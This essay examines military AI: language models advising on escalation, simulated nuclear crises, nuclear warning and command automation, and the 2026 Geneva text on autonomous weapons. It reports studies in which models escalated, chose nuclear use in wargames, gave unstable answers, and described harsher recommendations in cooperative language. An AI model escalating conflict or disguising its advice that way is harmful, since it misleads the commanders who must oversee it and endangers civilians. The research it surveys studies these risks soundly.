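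If an officer had 36 seconds to decide and no source except the list, most of the blame for a wrong approval belongs to whoever set the pace and the number of reviewers and left the old records in the database.

If reviewers have enough time, separate sources of information and the freedom to reject its suggestions, an army can use a target-finding program that would be far too inaccurate to control a weapon. But if reviewers catch few of the errors planted to test them, the program is in practice choosing the targets, and it should have to meet the same limits on area, time and type of target as an autonomous weapon.

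## Delegating decisions about escalation and nuclear use

Armed forces have also begun to use software for questions such as whether an enemy is about to invade, where bad advice could start a war. An officer who doubts a proposed target can look for a fact that settles the matter, such as whether the building is a school. There may be no such fact to tell a general whether the army across the border is about to invade, because the enemy's leaders may not have decided yet, and their decision may depend on what the general does first.

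### What an adviser to a headquarters does

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) write that the US government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. They imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives data on recent Russian troop movements to a model and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

To answer, the system must estimate what the Russians intend. It might assign a 10% chance to a planned invasion and 90% to an exercise. It then generates options, such as doing nothing, calling Moscow or moving a brigade to the border. It forecasts how Russia would respond to each option and recommends the one with the best expected outcome.

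Suppose the system forecasts that moving the brigade would deter half of all planned invasions, but that if the other army is only exercising, the move would frighten it into war 2% of the time. If the chance of a planned invasion is 10%, moving the brigade cuts the risk of war from 10% to 6.8% (half of 10%, plus 2% of 90%). If the chance is 3%, the move raises the risk from 3% to about 3.4%. The advice reverses when the estimated chance of a planned invasion falls below a threshold of just under 4%, and nobody can tell from satellite pictures whether the true figure is 3% or 10%.

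Advice about escalation is much harder to test than target recognition. Testers can photograph thousands of tractors to see whether a program mistakes them for targets, but there have been perhaps a few dozen serious crises between nuclear-armed states. If a program gave good advice in 30 crises out of 30, that would show only that it gives bad advice less than about 10% of the time. Even that would overstate its reliability, because its training text probably included how each crisis ended.

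Feedback from new crises is slow and ambiguous. If a general moves a brigade to deter an invasion and no invasion follows, the move may have worked, or nobody may have been planning to invade.

Simulators can check part of the advice. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* joins language models to a physics-based military simulation, so planners can ask questions in ordinary language and explore many courses of action. The physics simulation can predict whether a brigade would arrive in time, but not whether a president would feel too humiliated to back down.

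### Whether language models escalate

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early wargame experiment in which eight copies of a language model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, ten times each. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

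All five models escalated at the start, even when the game opened without a conflict, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions in that scenario were nuclear attacks, while GPT-4 launched none. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, once justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it," and used nuclear weapons in 7% of its actions.

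Elbaum and Panter thought the alarm over such results was premature. They reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%.

This is encouraging, but it also means that fewer than fifty extra words in a prompt can change the advice a government gets about war. The game also did not measure whether the gentler countries achieved their aims. An adviser that always recommended restraint would score very well, even though following its advice would help an aggressor.

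Neither experiment compared the models with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did, using 214 national security experts who formed 48 teams and advised the US president in an imaginary crisis in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same choices, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

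A model's overall agreement with experts can hide a dangerous difference. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's three priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The top priority was to protect American service members, which may explain why. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change any model's choices, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to predict how a particular enemy leader will behave.

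People sometimes escalate more than machines do. *Artificial Instinct*, by Jaffer and Jones, reports another Taiwan Strait game in which the humans kept escalating while the AI played defensively.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with teams of students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. Depending on the model, the models made the same choices as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. An officer who read only the explanations might not notice that the recommendations were getting harsher.

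### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 329 turns across 21 games.

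At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be only a threat, the other de-escalated 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
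|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because a rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the player intended. GPT-5.2 had chosen drastic but lesser actions, and its opponent could not tell that the further escalation was accidental. If the chance is 10% each time, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident.

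In Payne's games against other models, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and always lost when there was no deadline, but it used them in every game with a deadline and usually won. This should worry anyone buying such a system, because a buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was restrained. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

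The game's rules probably explain much of the 95% figure. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. Human players might also use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation and in which nobody really dies.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of having them play a long game. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation, and the researchers varied which real country had to decide. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

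GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between 95% and 2% can't be due only to the choice of models. Part of it arises because the 95% is a share of games, while the 2% is a share of decisions. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rules and the opponents' escalation may account for much of the rest.

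The models' answers were also unstable, which is more troubling for a headquarters. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it chose a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent models were not necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect real differences in strategy.

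A staff could at least ask the same question twenty times and show the commander how the answers vary. Experts also disagree, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

Games like these are most useful for ruling systems out. If a model's advice changes when somebody adds a deadline or repeats the question, commanders have good reason not to rely on it. Good results are weaker evidence that a model is reliable, because most games leave out much of what happens in a real crisis. A president can ask for more information, consult allies, send a private message or get scared. People in a real headquarters would also discuss the model's advice, and it would take a different experiment to learn whether this made them more or less aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced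 model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### When two automated forces meet

A crisis can also escalate without anyone asking an AI for strategic advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's patrol is automated too, it may fire back before an officer on either side knows what is happening.

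A harmless case from online shopping shows how automated systems can escalate when they react to each other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other's set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the prices by about 27%, and the more expensive copy reached nearly $24 million. Either rule might have worked well against a different competitor.

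Suppose two armies' automated systems each respond to an attack with 1.2 times the force they estimate they received. After 30 responses, the force used will have grown about 237-fold. If they respond with 0.9 times as much, it will have shrunk to about 4% of the original. Even if both armies program their systems to respond with equal force, the fighting will escalate if each side overestimates the attacks it receives.

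Faster responses leave people less time to intervene. Thirty responses take 30 hours if an officer needs an hour to approve each one, but only five minutes if machines respond every ten seconds.

A military can reduce the risk of escalation by letting machines stop incoming weapons but requiring a person to approve any attack on whoever launched them. A ship's gun that shoots down a missile gives the other side little to retaliate against. Limiting the number of shots would also help. But a force that pauses for approval may suffer heavy losses if the enemy's machines keep firing, and neither side can easily inspect the other's software.

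Software could also calm a crisis. If brigades near the border were loading their tanks onto trains to go home, it might detect this before an anxious general reacted to the previous day's pictures. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how nuclear warning systems process, verify and present information. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could instead speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

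Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the software finds. Evidence that the enemy's missiles are still in storage gives a leader a reason to wait. But knowing where every missile is may tempt the leader to destroy them first, and an enemy who suspects this may want to launch before losing them. As with target lists, commanders may also use the time that software saves to act sooner.

### The false alarm of 1983

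Nuclear command needs separate treatment because one mistake could kill millions of people within hours. The best-known near miss happened on 26 September 1983, when computers at a Soviet bunker outside Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. US-Soviet relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

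Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed no attack. He later said he had not been certain. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the computers had classified it as the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so he may not have prevented a nuclear war on his own. A program might also have rejected the alarm if its designers had required radar confirmation. But a trained model would have had no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and its designers might not have thought to include unusual reflections from clouds in its training data.

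Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, only about 1% of alarms are real. If a crisis raises the chance to one in 100, about 91% are real. Nobody knows the chance on any given day. If an advisory system exaggerates the enemy's hostility, leaders become more likely to believe a false alarm from a separate warning system.

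### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers, whom David Hoffman interviewed for *The Dead Hand* (2009). By these accounts, leaders would activate the system during a crisis. It would check for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the military leadership. If it found both, a few officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

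Perimeter might have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who was confident of retaliation could wait to see whether an alarm was real. But a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could have looked like an attack, and a few isolated officers would have had to decide what had happened.

Automatic retaliation can also make a threat more believable, because the enemy cannot hope that a person will lose their nerve. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes earlier experiments by the same researchers, which found that automation may add credibility because it reduces human control. This gives governments a reason to automate even if they know it is dangerous. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear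 command system, though outsiders don't know whether any machine would carry this out.

### Promises to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was not legally binding, set up no inspections, and did not define human control or specify where the decision begins.

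Jensen and colleagues report that by August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind. The exceptions were North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

A 2023 US bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have banned federal spending on launches without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it as a separate law. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 instead made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, which is weaker than an explicit ban with penalties.

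These commitments also cover different parts of the process. The 2024 law covers carrying out a president's decision, and the statement with China covers the decision itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Even Perimeter, as former officers describe it, could arguably satisfy the statement with China, because people in the bunker would make the final choice.

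In late 2026, experts disagree less about whether a machine should have authority to launch nuclear weapons than about what else it should be allowed to do. According to Agahi, US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and the government is modernising nuclear command and communications. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before adequate safeguards exist. It calls on all nuclear-armed countries to review how their systems could fail.

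### A human decision based on a machine's warning

Suppose satellites detect what looks like a missile launch from Russia. Software distinguishes the heat of rocket engines from other heat, estimates the missiles' paths and predicts where they will land. Officers assess the warning and contact the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine may take much less. After the assessment and the call, the president may have only a few minutes to decide.

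Even if AI were kept away from the launch order, almost everything the president knew about the attack when making the decision would have come through machines. Automation bias could make officers slow to question the warning, and a summary might leave out the detail that would have made them suspicious.

Independent sensors offer better protection. If satellites and radar each have a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a given period, and their errors are independent, the chance of both giving a false alarm is one in a million. But if the same faulty program interprets both sets of data, the chance could be close to one in 1,000. Officers therefore need to see radar data that has not passed through the program used for the satellite images. AI could still help by looking for innocent explanations, such as sunlight on clouds, as long as a failure to find one did not count as confirmation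 of an attack.

The president also needs more time. Much of the pressure to decide quickly comes from the fear that incoming missiles will destroy the country's own missiles before it can launch them. A country with enough submarines hidden at sea can retaliate later if its communications survive, so its leaders can wait to find out whether any missiles land.

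## Limits on autonomous weapons in the Geneva text

The governments that promised human control over nuclear launches never defined it. At the UN talks in Geneva, diplomats spent three years trying to specify what human control requires for autonomous weapons in conventional warfare, and on 4 September 2026 an expert group agreed on a text.

A hypothetical weapon helps show what the clauses would do. Suppose an army has a drone that can circle for six hours, looking for trucks that carry enemy air-defence radars. Before launch, a captain marks the area it may search. The drone carries one warhead and a frozen recognition model, and it dives into the first radar truck it recognises without asking anyone.

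### Control over a weapon that nobody is steering

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It caught on partly because people who otherwise disagreed could accept it. The best-known attempt to define it precisely is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapted a theory of free will which holds that people control an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. They set two conditions for machines.

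The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The captain wants to destroy radars without killing patients, so if a radar truck parks in a hospital courtyard, she has a strong reason to hold fire. A drone that can only recognise radar trucks will attack anyway. Although it has identified its target correctly, it is out of her control in this sense. Engineers could train it to recognise hospitals too, or she could confine the existing drone to an area without any.

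Under the second condition, tracing, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand its capabilities and the possible effects of using it, and must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible. Suppose an engineer knows that the model confuses weather radars with military ones, but doesn't know where the army will fly the drone. The captain knows that the search area contains a weather station, but nobody has told her about the fault. Neither satisfies the condition, because each lacks knowledge that the other has. A clear warning in the manual might fix this.

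On this account, an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds may meet neither condition, while a captain who launches the drone over desert she knows well may meet both. The account is hard to turn into law because tracking comes in degrees. Nearly every weapon responds to some of its users' reasons, and the philosophers don't say how much tracking is enough.

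Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is too limiting a concept because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which treats control as a fairly narrow authority over how others carry out orders, while command also includes leadership, decisions, and responsibility for the result. Their model is "mission command", a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The captain would tell the drone that the radars must be out of action before an air raid at dawn, and the drone would choose its route, timing and target.

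Armies already delegate to people in this way. But mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether a machine could meet several of its principles. If headquarters calls off the raid, a lieutenant who hears of it will see that the attack no longer has a purpose, while the drone will go on searching. Their objection also applies better to constant steering than to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which never required anyone to steer. Whichever word we use, the captain has to know what the drone will do with the freedom she gives it.

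The Geneva negotiators replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged delegates on 1 September to make sure that "human" applied to both "judgement" and "control". By the end of that week, the chair and Türkiye's delegate were both speaking of "control and human judgment", which leaves it slightly less clear who or what exercises control.

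### Which weapons the definition covers

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group held 30 days of formal sessions over three years. On the last evening the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates to "stop the clock", and they finished in the early hours of 5 September. They produced a non-binding "set of elements" that a future agreement might contain.

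The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous winter, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". The radar-hunting drone fits this definition even though the captain chose the search area and the type of truck, because setting target parameters doesn't exclude a weapon under the draft. The weapon also doesn't have to kill anyone, so a version that only smashed antennas would count.

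In September the chair explained that the definition in the final version depends on what a system "is capable of", according to the United Nations transcript of the last afternoon. The group had rejected proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function. The drone is therefore a LAWS even on a day when the captain approves every dive by radio, although she could then easily show that a human was exercising judgement.

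The September wording also mentions a "specific group of targets". In the chair's account, this means a group that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, rather than a category from which the system chooses targets. "Radar trucks of this type" is a category, so the definition covers the drone when it searches for them.

Suppose scouts have seen four radar trucks in a valley and the captain sends a drone after those four. The trucks look like a specific group, which would apparently put the attack outside the definition, much as it would make the weapon semi-autonomous under US policy. Yet the drone can still search for a category of targets. The chair told delegates to read the two sentences together and consistently, but did not explain which prevails in a case like this. A manufacturer that wanted to escape the rules would have reason to argue that its customers always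 select a specific group of targets.

### Effects that the captain can anticipate and limit

The December draft prohibits using lethal autonomous weapons systems "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC considers this clause essential because it applies the old ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks to machines that choose their own targets.

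The captain has to foresee what sorts of object the drone might hit, where, and who might be nearby, but not which particular truck it will hit. Over an uninhabited coast she can probably do this for all six hours. On the edge of a city, a radar truck that stood alone at noon may be parked beside a crowded market at five. Since the clause refers to the circumstances of use, the same drone could be lawful over the coast and unlawful over the city.

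Delegations fought until the last night over how well the user of an autonomous weapon must be able to predict its effects. The July draft required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 3 September records Chile's complaint that explainability no longer ranked with the other three. The adopted report contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

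In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the text still requires that the use and expected effects of a LAWS "can be understood". This is a much weaker requirement than reliability, because a captain can understand that a drone is unreliable. The prohibition would still apply if the drone performed badly enough, but an army that preferred not to measure the drone's error rate could point out that the text does not require it to.

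### Targets, hours, area and number of attacks

As one measure for keeping human judgement and control, the draft asks states to restrict the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the geographical area, and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch listed these restrictions among the elements worth keeping, and it did not include them in the deletions it reported after the adoption.

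The restrictions can greatly reduce the risk of attacking the wrong target. Suppose the drone flies at 120 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide, so that it can search 720 square kilometres in six hours. If every 20 square kilometres contains one harmless vehicle that resembles a radar truck, such as a television van with a dish, the drone will pass 36 of them. If it has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a target and finds no real radar truck to attack first, it has about a 52% chance of diving into a harmless vehicle (1 − 0.98^36). If the captain limits the flight to one hour, the drone will pass only six, and the chance falls to about 11%.

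She could instead keep the six hours and shrink the area to 120 square kilometres. The drone would pass the same six vehicles repeatedly, giving it more chances to misidentify one from a new angle, and other vehicles would enter the area. A short flight and a small area therefore provide different protections, and a commander who has only one of them may be less protected than she thinks.

The limit on engagements could apply to each drone or to a group launched together. Each drone has one warhead, so if an army launches twenty and each counts separately, every drone respects a limit of one while the army makes up to twenty attacks that no person has approved individually. The draft refers to "the scale of the operation", which suggests that the limit should cover all twenty together.

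The draft sets no numerical limits for these measures. Six hours might be acceptable in one place and ten minutes too long in another, so a single figure for all weapons would make little sense. Still, an army can satisfy the wording by setting a six-hour flight limit on a weapon whose battery lasts only six hours. The draft also says that states "should" take these measures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records In den Bosch explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" in one paragraph because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

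### Switching it off

States should also make sure that people can deactivate a LAWS in good time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. These two safeguards protect people in very different situations.

Suppose the enemy jams the drone's radio two hours into the flight, and an hour later the captain learns that a refugee convoy is entering the search area. She can't contact the drone. If it has a timer that makes it harmless when the six hours run out, it arguably satisfies the clause, but it will keep searching for targets among the refugees for another three hours. The timer mainly protects people who might find the drone the next day, much as a self-destruct mechanism in a mine protects people who might come across it later.

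An army could program a drone that loses its radio link to fly home, or crash somewhere empty, after ten minutes without a signal from the captain. But the enemy could then send the drone home by switching on a jammer, which would remove most of the reason for giving it autonomy against jamming. Armies that want drones that can operate through jamming are therefore likely to insist on the "or" in the Geneva text.

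### When the drone changes its own mission

Under another measure in the December draft, states would ensure that a system can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". In September the chair replaced such terms with "material" throughout the text because he thought words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, though "material" may be no clearer.

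A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the clause to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. This reading seems right for a drone that only changes course. The table applies the clause to five changes the drone might make in flight.

| What the drone does | How the clause treats it |
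|---|---|
| Flies around a storm | Allowed, because the authorised area and target stay the same |
| Learns to ignore a new kind of jamming while navigating | Allowed on Türkiye's reading |
| Searches ten kilometres beyond the marked area after finding nothing | Needs a person's agreement |
| Adds fuel trucks to its targets because they often park near radars | Needs a person's agreement |
| Adjusts its recognition model after passing decoys, and now takes television vans for radar trucks | Unclear |

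The last row matters most for learning in use, but the draft doesn't define "mission parameters". If they are only what the captain entered before launch, learning doesn't change them, because the drone is still looking for radar trucks in the same valley. If they include the set of objects the drone would attack, a drone that learns to classify different objects as radar trucks has changed its own target list. The broader reading makes more sense, because the captain authorised attacks on radar trucks, not on whatever the model might later classify as one. A state that wanted adaptive weapons would probably prefer the narrower reading.

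On the broader reading, somebody must also decide when a change is material. Engineers could keep a fixed set of test pictures and treat a change as material if it moves any harmless object above the attack threshold. Nobody could review the results mid-flight, so the simplest way to comply would be to freeze target recognition. The clause would then come close to the ICRC's stricter view that a weapon is probably unlawful if its functioning can change after an attack begins.

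A different provision covers learning between flights. When engineers retrain the model overnight on the day's footage, the December draft asks for a new review if the change significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Each state would conduct its own reviews. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, so other governments would have to take the results on trust.

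### What the drafters took out

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria similarly told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The table compares the December draft with what followed.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By the adoption in September 2026 |
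|---|---|---|
| Which law applies | International law, in particular IHL | Only the law of armed conflict |
| Weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
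| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Kinds of target | "Military objects" within a defined perimeter | The restriction on targets had gone by July |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named | In the July draft, then gone |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the loss of the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. In den Bosch said the paragraph might return in later negotiations. Armenia and India had also asked for language on diversion, the risk that these weapons end up with someone other than the buyer.

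For the captain, the most important loss is probably the measure on targets, though she wouldn't notice it because her drone hunts military radars. An army could now send the same type of drone after delivery vans that the enemy sometimes uses to carry ammunition, and still follow every measure on the list.

### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants to close this gap with a rule that armies may use LAWS only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. It illustrates the gap with a civilian bus that has stopped carrying soldiers by the time the weapon strikes.

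The ICRC working paper's other proposal is to ban LAWS that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations, because it would have to recognise civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces would want anti-personnel weapons once armies had them. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that attacks on sight could hardly meet that standard. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify these weapons. None of these reasons depends on the argument that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, so people who reject that argument can still support the ban.

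Two cases from the war in Ukraine show what each rule would add. In the reported trial near Chasiv Yar, quadcopters were to attack any target in a set area, including soldiers on foot, which the ban on targeting people would forbid. That ban would not have covered the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because its model was trained to recognise propane tanks and its target profile included no people. The second rule would have forbidden that attack even if the drone had hit its intended target, because a propane tank at a city petrol station is not a military objective by nature.

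A unit that expects a night assault across empty ground might want a gun that fires at anyone who approaches, and the ban would forbid it even if no civilian had been there for months. The best argument for the ban in this case is that a wounded soldier crawling back would look much the same to the gun's sensors as one crawling forward. The ban does not cover the captain's drone, even though there are people in the radar truck, and it would not cover a drone that targets tanks.

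Armies can apply this kind of rule more easily than the general clauses. An inspector can check whether a target profile describes a truck or a person, but honest lawyers may disagree about whether the captain could anticipate the effects of a six-hour flight.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and some other states argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint in March. Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important, but thinks each state should decide what form that control takes. It also thinks these weapons could help armies comply with the law. The United States has been more accommodating about the text. On 3 September its delegate praised the overall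 approach and said the remaining work was to state legal principles accurately and mark clearly which passages were not existing law. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant human control.

Their position is somewhat persuasive. Deliberately attacking civilians is already a crime, and indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, so two of the draft's three prohibitions on use add almost nothing to existing law. If the captain's drone cannot reliably tell radar trucks from television vans, she breaks the law by launching it over a town, whether or not the Geneva text is adopted.

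IHL mostly prescribes results and leaves open how to achieve them. The captain can't learn from it whether six hours is too long, or whether she may launch a weapon she can't call back. States also disagree about what counts as a single attack, and so about how much she must check beforehand. Austria wants common rules partly to prevent what it called "a myriad of national approaches". Simple prohibitions can also be useful because nobody has to work out proportionality before obeying them.

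The adopted text also leaves most of these questions unanswered. It lists what the captain should limit but lets her government set the limits. The states that think new rules are unnecessary have helped produce rules that add little to existing law, which makes their argument stronger than it was in December. The ICRC's two proposals would change what armies may do, so a state's support for them is a better test of whether it wants new law.

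### Weapons software outside the text

A program that only recommends targets is not a LAWS, because a person approves the attack. The December draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. Its measures on area, duration and number of attacks would not apply if an officer took ten seconds to approve a list that Maven generated, and they would not have applied to the missiles that hit the school in Minab.

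The capability test might cover some of these systems. Suppose a headquarters program finds radar trucks, assigns drones to them and waits for an officer to press "approve", but a technician can switch off that step in the settings. The program and drones together are arguably capable of attacking without intervention, even if the army always leaves the step on. If the manufacturer builds in the approval step so that nobody can remove it, the test doesn't cover the system, however carelessly officers use it. Manufacturers therefore have a good incentive to make the approval step hard to remove, but not to design it for careful review.

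Two civil society groups discussed "military AI beyond weapons" and "the retreat from 'meaningful'" at a side event on 1 September listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Delegates had no mandate to include military AI beyond weapons in the text.

The text also sets no limits on training as such. The December draft covers testing, biased data sets and learning during a mission, but not what a developer may reward a system for in a simulator. An air-combat program that earned 200 points for every kill would face the same rules as one that learned from labelled pictures. Compliance with a clause on rewards would be hard to verify, but the removal of the references to design and development gives governments less reason to ask about training at all. The adopted version also excludes police use because it covers only armed conflict.

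### The November conference

The text then went to the CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. The ICRC and many governments wanted the conference to start negotiating a binding treaty. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not solve anything.

Support for binding rules had grown during the autumn. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of CCW members (70 of 128). In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. By the middle of the conference, according to Jurist, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

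General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and some of the 163 states that voted for this one may not want a treaty. The committee also decides by majority, whereas the CCW requires consensus, so a single state can block an agreement there however many others support it.

| State or group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding CCW protocol |
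| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | No new restrictions, and further discussion within the CCW |
| China | A mandate that everyone could accept, and continued development of rules |
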